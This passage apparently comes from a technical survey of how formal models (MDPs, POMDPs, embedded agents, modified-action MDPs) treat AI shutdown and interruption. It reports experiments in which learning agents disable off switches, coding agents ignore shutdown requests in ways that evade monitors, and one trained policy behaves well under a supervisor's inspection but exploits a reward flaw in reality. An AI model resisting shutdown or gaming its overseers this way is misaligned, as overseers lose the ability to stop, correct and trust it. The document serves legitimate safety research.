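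*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserted shutdown requests into coding agents' work in three settings, one based on real developers' conversations and two on standard benchmarks. A model that complied in one setting did not always comply in another, and the form of non-compliance also varied. On the benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued more commands for their task, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals or postponements would have missed them.

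A distance based on rewards can miss differences between settings that affect a model's behaviour. Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, expects agents to be more likely to honour an urgent request backed by good reasons than an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task. If so, a test with well-explained requests could overstate compliance in a deployment where people give no reasons, even if the rewards and available actions were identical.

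## What the model assumes and what relaxing each assumption costs

Few real agents fit the definition of an MDP exactly. Gunter and colleagues concede that the model covers only fixed policies, finite sets of states and fully observable environments, but they argue that most of these limits can be removed by state augmentation, which adds memory, beliefs or other variables to the state until the Markov property holds again. Three other assumptions are harder to relax: that the environment stays the same while the agent decides, that goals are sums of rewards, and that the agent is separate from its environment.

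### Agents that keep learning

An agent that learns while it acts has no fixed policy. Suppose the three-state machine complies with its first request with probability 0.1, and each reprimand for ignoring a request raises this probability by 0.1. No fixed rule over Work, Requested and Off describes this machine, but one can if the state also includes the number of reprimands, $k$. The machine then complies in Requested with probability $0.1(k+1)$, up to a maximum of 1.

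Gunter and colleagues treat a neural network's weights the same way. A 16-bit weight has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible values, so $n$ weights have $2^{16n}$ possible settings, and each state of the original MDP splits into that many states. (The paper gives the number as $16^n$, which is far too low.) Ten weights have about $10^{48}$ settings. They reply that most of these settings cannot result from any possible history, and that testing a language model does not require listing its states.

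Adding the weights to the state gives a larger MDP in which we can describe a learning agent, but it does not make theorems about near-optimal policies apply to that agent. If the weights affect only the agent's choices, the best action in the larger MDP does not depend on them. With the original rewards, the optimal policy for the machine above is still to ignore every request, however many reprimands it has had. Acting as the weights determine is just one policy in the larger MDP, and usually not a near-optimal one.

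### Hidden states

An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o)}$$

The sum uses the old belief to predict the probability of each next state. Multiplying by $O(o \mid s')$, the probability of the observation in state $s'$, gives more weight to states in which the observation is more likely. Dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

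Take the machine with the faulty request light, which comes on with probability 0.95 in Requested and 0.05 in Work, and suppose the machine cannot see its rewards. After one step of work and one light, the probability of a real request was 68%. If the machine carries on anyway, it can be in Requested at the next step only if it was in Work before, so the predicted probability is $0.1 \times 0.32 = 0.032$. If the light comes on again, the new belief is

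$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.032}{0.95 \times 0.032 + 0.05 \times 0.968} = 0.39$$

If the light stays off, the probability of a request falls to about 0.2%.

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, so beliefs can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. But even with only two hidden states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so this MDP is continuous. Rounding beliefs to whole percentages makes it finite but loses some accuracy, and with ten hidden states there are then about four trillion possible beliefs. A commenter in the forum discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* points out that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method, whereas efficient methods exist for finite MDPs.

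Theorems that swap rewards between states do not carry over to beliefs, because the reward for an action under a belief is an average of its rewards in the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. If carrying on earns 1 in Work and 0 in Requested, it earns 0.61 for a machine that assigns a 39% probability to Requested. Changing that reward would also change the rewards for other beliefs.

As Gunter and colleagues note, their proofs about near-optimal policies do not require the agent to see the state. However, an agent with poor observations may have no policy that comes close enough to the best fully informed one, in which case the theorem does not cover that agent.

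### Worlds the agent has not considered

An agent in a POMDP may not know which state it is in, but it knows which states exist and how likely each transition is. Gunter and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by combining all the MDPs that the agent considers possible into one. For example, if a transition has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.6, the combined MDP contains one copy of the world for each value, and the agent is unsure which copy it is in. Twenty such uncertainties require $2^{20}$ copies, or about a million, although evidence soon makes many of them irrelevant.

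This works only if the real world is among the copies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that it generally cannot be, because an agent that is part of the world is too small to hold a complete model of it. More computing power does not necessarily help. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

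Even with a complete list of candidate worlds, the agent may not be able to learn which one is real. Suppose the left door leads permanently to Off and the right door leads to a reward of 1 per step in one world, and the doors are reversed in the other. Whatever policy the agent follows, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door first in at least one of the worlds, and it cannot recover from that mistake. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies such traps as the main obstacle to learning across many environments. It proves that a single policy can do as well as possible in every environment of a countable class if all of them are "value-stable", which roughly means that early mistakes do no lasting harm. An absorbing Off state with a low reward violates this condition.

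### Time to think

In an MDP, nothing happens until the agent chooses an action. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that an agent built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. They describe a fix by computer scientist Stuart Russell, which runs the agent's program for a fixed time per step, such as 0.01 seconds. If the program has not chosen an action in that time, a default action takes effect and the computation continues in the next step, so the state must include the unfinished computation.

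The default action, which the agent takes while it is still deciding, can determine whether it counts as obedient. If each step lasts ten milliseconds, a machine that needs half a second to consider a shutdown request takes fifty steps to decide. It ignores the request during that time if the default is to keep working, but obeys before reaching a decision if the default is to stop.

The length of a step also affects the guarantee for fixed policies in the previous section. The factor $B$, which limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall, grows roughly as $1/(1-\lambda)^2$. If the steps are a hundred times shorter, $1-\lambda$ is a hundred times smaller and $B$ is ten thousand times larger. A given fault is a hundred times less likely in each step, so overall the guarantee is a hundred times weaker, although neither the machine nor the fault has changed.

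### Goals that no reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on the history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

In a version of one of their examples, a machine alternates between Day and Night and can work or rest in each. Its owner wants it to work exactly one shift and does not mind which. Let $x$ be the extra return from working by day instead of resting, and $y$ the extra return from working at night.

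| Behaviour | Acceptable? | Return, compared with always resting |
|---|---|---|
| Work by day only | Yes | $x$ |
| Work at night only | Yes | $y$ |
| Work both shifts | No | $x + y$ |
| Always rest | No | 0 |

If both acceptable policies are better than resting, $x$ and $y$ are positive. Working both shifts is then better than either acceptable policy, so no reward function ranks the two acceptable policies above the other two.

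In random small environments, usually with four states and three actions, Markov rewards almost always failed to express some of the sampled sets of acceptable policies. They failed more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. An efficient algorithm can tell whether a suitable reward function exists and find one if it does. But even if two environments each have a suitable reward function, there may be no single function that works in both, which is a problem for a designer who wants the same behaviour in testing and deployment.

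In another of the paper's examples, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Shutdown can raise the same problem. If nobody ever asks a machine to stop, a machine that would comply and one that would refuse have the same return under every reward function, so a designer cannot use rewards to express a preference between them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, establish exactly when rewards are enough. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, and prove that a Markov reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth concerns adding the same first step $t$ to different histories.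 For a history $h$ with utility $u(h)$, it requires

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. A shared first step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. The owner's preferences about shifts break this rule, because working at night is better after a day of rest and worse after a day of work. State augmentation solves this problem. If the state at night records whether the machine worked that day, the owner can reward it for doing the opposite.

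Augmentation does not help when preferences violate the other axioms. Suppose the owner of the three-state machine wants as much work as possible, provided the machine has at least a 50% chance of complying with its first request. The owner prefers a machine that always complies, worth 5.26, to one that always ignores requests, worth 9.17, because the second fails the requirement. But a coin toss between the two machines meets the requirement and is worth 7.22 on average, so the owner prefers the toss to the compliant machine. This violates independence, which requires that mixing both options with the same third option never reverses a preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies when rewards can express goals that involve several objectives or risk aversion.

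Thornley's shutdown proposal drops completeness, so under this theorem no Markov reward can represent the preferences he wants agents to have. Cullen and colleagues could still use rewards to train models towards neutrality because those rewards depended on the model's earlier attempts at the same task.

### Agents inside their environments

In the standard model, the environment affects the agent only through what the agent observes, and the agent affects the environment only through its actions, so nothing in the environment can rewrite the policy. In reality, an overseer may override an agent's chosen action, and some deployed agents have gained access to the programs that grade them.

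Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and never has to think about his own brain, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her world, has to reason about herself, and has parts that can change or work against her.

The five-and-ten problem shows why it can be hard for an agent to reason about itself. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take \$5 or \$10. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking \$5 yields more, it takes \$5, and otherwise it takes \$10. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes \$10 it gets nothing". It would then take \$5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic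 an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem this means the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes \$5.

In an MDP, the transition function specifies what follows every action, including actions the agent never takes. The comparison between complying and ignoring in the three-state machine depends on this. By contrast, an agent inside its environment has to work out for itself what would happen if it acted differently.

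Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two steps. First, they put the agent's program and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines what that policy actually is. Second, they let the environment run the agent, so it also determines how much computation the agent gets. This leaves a single sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, whose value is

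$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the environment, $u$ scores the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The only choice left is the programmers' choice of the initial program $\pi_1$, so the equation has no maximum over actions.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a pattern of cells in a grid that changes according to fixed rules. The agent scores 1 at each step for as long as a part called its heart survives. The pattern may drift away from its original cells, so $\pi_t$ may soon refer to a part of the grid that no longer contains the agent. They point out that what it means for an agent to live or die then depends on where one draws its boundary. In an MDP the modeller can label a state Off, but here someone also has to decide which cells must stop changing before the agent counts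 as shut down.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explores a smaller change, in which a version of AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations, with mixed results. None of this work has yet led to theorems about shutdown comparable to those for MDPs.

### Environments that respond to the policy

The environment may respond to the policy itself as well as to the agent's actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. Other drivers may cut in front of these cars more often if they know the cars always drive cautiously. In the paper's model, rewards and transition probabilities depend on the state, the action and the whole policy.

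The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, open box alone. In the version by Bell and colleagues, a player who takes only the closed box with probability $p$ receives $10p$ on average when doing so, and $5 + 10p$ when taking both. Taking both always yields 5 more. But the policy as a whole is worth

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p$$

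so the best policy is to take only the closed box every time.

Something similar can happen with shutdown. Suppose the three-state machine's owner can read its code, and switches it on with a probability equal to its probability $c$ of complying with a request. Before the owner decides, the machine's value is

$$\frac{c}{0.109 + 0.081c}$$

The policy's value rises from 0 for an agent that never complies to 5.26 for one that always does, so always complying is the best policy. Yet whenever a request arrives, ignoring it is worth more than complying, which is worth 0. An agent that learns the value of each action separately will gradually learn to ignore requests, and the owner will stop switching it on.

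Bell and colleagues study value-based learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy in an environment that depends on its policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The Bellman optimality equation fails in such environments, and so does the theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal. For example, if a killer can predict your policy and goes to whichever of two cities you are more likely to choose, the best policy is to toss a fair coin.

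Treating the choice of a whole policy as one action at the start makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. However, there are infinitely many randomised policies, and what the agent learns about an action under one policy may not hold under another. Another option is to model the other people as players in a game, but game theory usually assumes that players respond rationally, and drivers and owners may not. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent for small problems of this kind. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes using environments that simulate the agent to test how well it takes its own behaviour into account.

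### A standard model of environments but not of agents

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. It attributes this to a first dogma, a focus on environments. The second dogma treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. The third is the reward hypothesis, that maximising reward can represent every goal. The paper recommends dropping the first two and keeping the third only with its limits in mind.

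A policy can model an agent only once somebody has described the environment, because the policy assigns actions to the environment's states. Splitting one state into two changes the policy's domain even if the agent is the same.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent more generally, as any rule that gives the probabilities of actions for each history. It defines an environment as the same kind of rule with actions and observations exchanged, so the mathematics alone does not determine which of the two is the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) adds limits on what the agent can store and perceive, and treats a robot's camera as part of the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference.

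*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) goes further than *Three Dogmas*. It calls MDPs, optimal policies and expected sums of rewards "antithetical" to the study of agents that never stop learning, and argues for replacing all three.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept much of the criticism but object that *Three Dogmas* recommends adaptation without defining it. Their account combines improvement towards a goal with an open-ended search for new ways of living, like evolution's. They argue that biological goals violate completeness, because some options, such as grass and grasshoppers, can't be ranked against each other, and that limits such as a maximum acceptable risk of death violate independence. They also endorse an argument that MDPs, by definition,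 leave out unknown unknowns.

These criticisms show that a policy describes an agent incompletely, but they do not show that conclusions drawn from it are wrong. A commenter in the forum discussion who had studied why agents with different goals might seek similar means argues that starting with more complex environments would have taken much more time for little benefit, because theorems are easier to prove in MDPs.

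### When the whole history is the state

Defenders of MDPs can also argue that the model is completely general. If the state is the entire history, the Markov property holds automatically because the state includes everything in the past. Bowling and colleagues note that any utility function over histories can be turned into a reward function by making each step's reward the change in utility it brings. The result is a valid MDP with infinitely many states. The original poster in the forum discussion suggests treating histories as states for this reason, and objects to the assumption of finitely many states rather than to the Markov property.

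But *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that keep learning after deployment, points out that a history can never recur. Some theorems about shutdown depend on the agent returning to the same state. Krakovna and Kramar's lower bound on how often an agent avoids shutdown is $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of new states that the agent can revisit indefinitely. If states are histories, $n$ is 0, so the bound is also 0, which any agent meets.

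Turner and colleagues' result for patient agents relies on counting loops in a finite MDP, but an MDP whose states are histories has no loops and infinitely many states. In the earlier example, each of the four loops (Off and three jobs) gave a fixed reward per step, and a patient agent avoided Off for 3/4 of reward functions. Suppose instead that every history has its own independent reward between 0 and 1. The machine then enters a new state at each step, whether it is off or doing a job. The long-run average reward on each of the four paths is 1/2 with probability 1, so an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to avoid shutdown.

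The original figure of 3/4 therefore relied on the assumption that a goal cannot depend on whether it is the first or second day of a job. Recording the agent's actions as well can change the figure again, as in the earlier count of histories.

Other results still hold. If the history MDP keeps the original rewards, each history has the same future as the state it ends in, so the bisimulation distance between the two MDPs is zero. Gunter and colleagues prove for finite MDPs that merging states with the same rewards and futures does not change how long near-optimal policies can take to shut down, provided the safe set is merged in the same way. The probability that a given policy reaches Off does not change either. This suggests testing any conclusion about shutdown by splitting a state into two copies that behave identically and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Conclusions based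 on counts of reward functions fail this test, since splitting Off into several states makes avoiding it less common.

In practice, modellers need something between a few states and the full history. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) studies rules that assign each history to one of a manageable number of states, and shows that agents with suitable rules can still act optimally in a wide range of environments. The agent's policy can respond only to differences between histories that the rule preserves. The three-state machine returns to the same Work state after ignoring a request, so its policy cannot depend on whether anyone has ever asked it to stop.

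## Experiments with learning agents that are interrupted

Most of the theorems above apply to a finished policy. But a policy usually comes from training, and people may stop or override an agent while it is still learning. Whether the agent then learns to avoid being stopped depends on the training rule as well as the MDP.

### Interruption as a change of policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or bring in boxes from outside. The second job matters more and earns a larger reward. Half the time it rains while the robot is out, and somebody has to shut it down and carry it back in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, which gives it a reason to stay inside, although nobody meant the shutdowns to be part of its task.

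Their remedy leaves the environment alone and treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy:

$$\text{INT}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it follows during an interruption, such as standing still. $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or somebody has pressed a button. $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption then works.

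A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule for raising $\theta$ to 1 under which its own policy becomes, in the limit, as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such an agent learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again, however often people interrupt it.

$\theta$, the probability that the stop signal takes effect, has to rise gradually because an agent that always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. One schedule that works sets $\theta$ to $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. The signal still fails 10% of the time on the hundredth visit and 1% of the time on the ten-thousandth, and these failures would be a serious drawback in an emergency.

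Planning for interruptions changes how an agent behaves. In one of the paper's examples, the discount factor is 0.5 and staying in one room gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Moving to another room gives 1 per step, for a total of 2, but an interruption there forces the agent to return without reward. If interruptions happen half the time, the expected total for moving falls to 1.6. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays where it is and is never interrupted, whereas a safely interruptible agent learns to move.

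Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move one estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.
- Sarsa: $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, which uses the next action that actually takes place.

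During an interruption, an override chooses the agent's action. Sarsa's estimates therefore include the effect of future interruptions on reward, while Q-learning's do not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version computes its target with an $a'$ drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an override chose the real action.

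The three-state machine shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. Suppose it can block requests, as in one of the earlier versions, and an override makes it comply with nearly every request. Somebody restarts it after each shutdown so that training can continue. Q-learning still assigns Requested a value of 8.26, as if the machine could ignore the request. Working is then worth 9.17 and blocking 9.00, so the machine keeps working. Sarsa assigns Requested a value of about 0, because compliance nearly always follows. Never blocking is then worth only about 5.26, so the machine learns to block.

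Q-learning disregards only the override. In this machine, a request also takes up a step that gives no reward, and that lost step is part of the transition function. If requests came in more than about 12% of working steps, Q-learning would learn to block them too.

The proofs for both algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out an absorbing Off state. They therefore cover interruptions after which the agent resumes, as in repeated training runs, but not a final shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised, uncomputable agent that learns to do well in every deterministic computable environment. They present this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

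An agent should not always disregard interruptions. If it has to stop at two o'clock every night, its owners would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested larger learning systems on a small grid that represents a warehouse. The agent moves one cell at a time, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. The route to the goal passes through a corridor with an interruption cell. Half the time, entering this cell traps the agent until the episode ends, for a total of −100 points. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button away from the direct route.

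An agent gets the most reward by pressing the button. The designers wanted it to leave the button alone, so they also kept a hidden score that counted only episodes without an interruption.

Two agents were trained for a million steps each. One used A2C, an on-policy algorithm, which learns about the policy it is currently following. The other used Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm derived from Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another. The training was repeated with 20 random seeds, and the worst quarter of the runs were dropped. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. The detour to the button changed A2C's hidden score by only 4 points.

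Rainbow's result depended on how the program recorded its actions. When the agent chose "left" in the corridor, the interruption replaced this with "up", which kept the agent in place. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up". If it had learned from "left", it would have experienced moving left in the corridor as failing half the time. The interruption would then have been part of the transition function, and disabling it would have been worth the detour.

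A companion test reversed which behaviour was desirable. On the way to a reward of 50, the agent could drink whisky for an extra 5, after which 90% of its moves were random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated later rewards as if it could still walk straight to the goal. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues attributed both results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning.

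### Modified-action MDPs

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong. The paper defines a modified-action MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function can describe a supervisor's override, a damaged motor or a ban on certain actions. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

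An agent can avoid unwelcome modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they restrict it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger them, for example one that looks harmless to a supervisor who reads it. Which of these a training procedure encourages depends on its objective.

*Reward maximisation* means finding the policy with the highest total reward, taking modifications into account. Evolution strategies do this by trying variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. They encourage both kinds of avoidance.

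Q-learning's objective is *Bellman optimality*. $P_A$ does not appear in the Bellman optimality equation, so the solution is the optimal policy for the unmodified MDP, and Q-learning encourages neither kind of avoidance.

*Virtual policy value* estimates the value of a policy as if the agent's own next action will be carried out. This is the objective of the repaired version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. $P_A$ again drops out, and the result is the same as for Q-learning.

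*Empirical policy value* is the objective of ordinary Sarsa. It uses the next action that is actually executed, so it accounts for modifications at later steps, but it treats the current action as if it will not be modified. It therefore encourages the agent to avoid states where actions are modified, but not to adapt its policy to escape modification. In some modified-action MDPs, no policy satisfies this objective.

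All four objectives lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP. They come apart only when something changes the agent's actions.

To compare them, Langlois and Everitt built a task in which an agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it in reality. The environment reverses its choice 10% of the time. In the simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the job honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

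The table gives the policies that training produced, with the average reward per episode that follows from these rules.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

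An agent that always chose reality and did the job honestly would average 1.8. In all 100 of its training runs, each algorithm arrived at the policy shown.

The supervisor catches Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa almost every time, and these two algorithms never adapt. Ordinary Sarsa retreats to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies produce a policy that behaves well under inspection but, in the real environment, exploits a flaw in the reward function. Langlois and Everitt liken this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can benefit from misbehaving. The algorithm found this policy without a model of the supervisor, only by comparing the total rewards of different policies. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, even though they earn the least reward, because their failures make the flaw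 in the reward function obvious.

They also ran all four algorithms on smaller versions of the two gridworlds, for 100 million steps and 15 runs each.

| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | No |

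Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning does not predict what happens. Nor does it separate ordinary Sarsa from evolution strategies, which behaved differently under the supervisor's inspection. What matters is whether the training objective includes the modifications, and at which steps. (The Virtual Sarsa result on the off switch is a little less clean than the table suggests. Its rate of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability from a fixed learning rate.)

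No algorithm behaved well in both gridworlds, because each either took modified actions into account or ignored them. A designer can get the desired behaviour in both by using Q-learning and treating the whisky differently from the off switch. If the program records the move the agent intended after drinking, rather than the random move that took place, the agent will learn that its moves often go wrong after whisky. This works only when the modification depends on the agent's choice in the current state. An ordinary transition function cannot represent a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

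These results show that the MDP alone is not always enough to predict an agent's behaviour. All the agents in the simulation task faced the same states, rewards, transitions and supervisor, but training produced three different policies. Assuming that a capable agent is near-optimal would not have helped without also deciding which problem it is near-optimal for. Q-learning's policy is optimal for the task without the supervisor but the worst in the table when the supervisor is included.

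An agent's current policy is not enough to predict what it will learn next. If the supervisor left and training continued, Q-learning's policy would stay the same, while ordinary Sarsa would switch from the simulation to reality. Modelling an agent as a policy leaves out this difference unless the state includes the learning rule and its estimates.

The experiments are small, and the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. These results also provide little evidence about language models, which developers usually train with policy-gradient methods that adjust the policy directly. A2C, which learned to press the button, is also a policy-gradient method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

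### Training agents to be neutral about when they stop

A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will stop it. Thornley proposes instead that an agent should allow for shutdown but not care when it comes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time.
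- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different lengths of time.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. For example, a POST agent that collects coins might choose at random between a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 4. It would still choose at random if the long run offered 5, although it prefers 5 coins to 4 in runs of the same length. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and Thornley uses this incompleteness to avoid the conclusions of his own theorems about shutdown buttons.

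Agents with incomplete preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley argues that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Its choices then depend on what it planned earlier, so its policy is a function of the current state only if the state includes the plan.

An ordinary MDP cannot force an agent to choose at random, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Thornley therefore uses partial observability, which made coin tosses useful in the corridor example. The agent repeats the same task many times, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. It cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot simply alternate. The reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ on attempt $i$ is

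$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

This is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Here $a$ is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of the chosen length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have chosen it if it had spread its choices evenly.

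With $\lambda = 0.9$, two lengths and 32 attempts, an agent that always collects the most it can earns 15.9 in total if it chooses the same length every time. It earns 32.7 on average if it chooses each length with equal probability. Dividing by $m$ also matters, because the agent would otherwise favour long runs, which contain more coins.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this reward on simple agents in gridworlds. They measured *neutrality*, which is the entropy of the agent's choice of length on the 0 to 1 scale described earlier, and *usefulness*, which is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They proved that the best policies under DReST have the highest possible score on both measures, and their agents learned to be neutral and useful. But each agent kept its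 policy in a table and learned a single gridworld, so the experiment could not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new gridworlds.

Cullen and colleagues took up that question in 2026 with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with different designs. Each gridworld had a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers used two learning algorithms, A2C and the more recent PPO, and trained each for 100 million steps with five random seeds.

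| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality, new gridworlds | Usefulness, training gridworlds | Usefulness, new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.886 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.921 | 0.742 |

An agent that chooses one length 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.75. Under the behavioural definition, such an agent still lacks a preference, and the theory requires only that its choices be random to some non-trivial degree.

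The experimenters were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful in new gridworlds, and they suggest that random choices reduce overfitting to the training gridworlds. Tuning could also explain the difference, because for PPO they searched 48 combinations of settings for DReST and only 18 for the ordinary reward. The DReST agents may also have chosen short runs more often, which would have given them fewer chances to make mistakes.

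In the first language-model experiment, in April 2026, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was given a written description of a gridworld and chose among five courses of action. After training with an ordinary reward, it always pressed the button and took the larger coin. After DReST training, it pressed the button in 436 of 1,000 tests and always took the best coin available for the length it had chosen. It sometimes gave plainly wrong reasons for skipping the button, writing in one answer that pressing it would bring no immediate advantage in collecting coins.

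Choosing at random in such tests matters only as a step towards agents that do not resist shutdown. An agent should not resist if it is unwilling to give anything up to change when shutdown happens. To infer this unwillingness from random choice, Thornley needs a further condition, that an agent lacking a preference between two outcomes will not accept worse versions of both just to make one of them more likely. He argues that any competent agent would meet this condition, but whether a trained model does is an empirical question.

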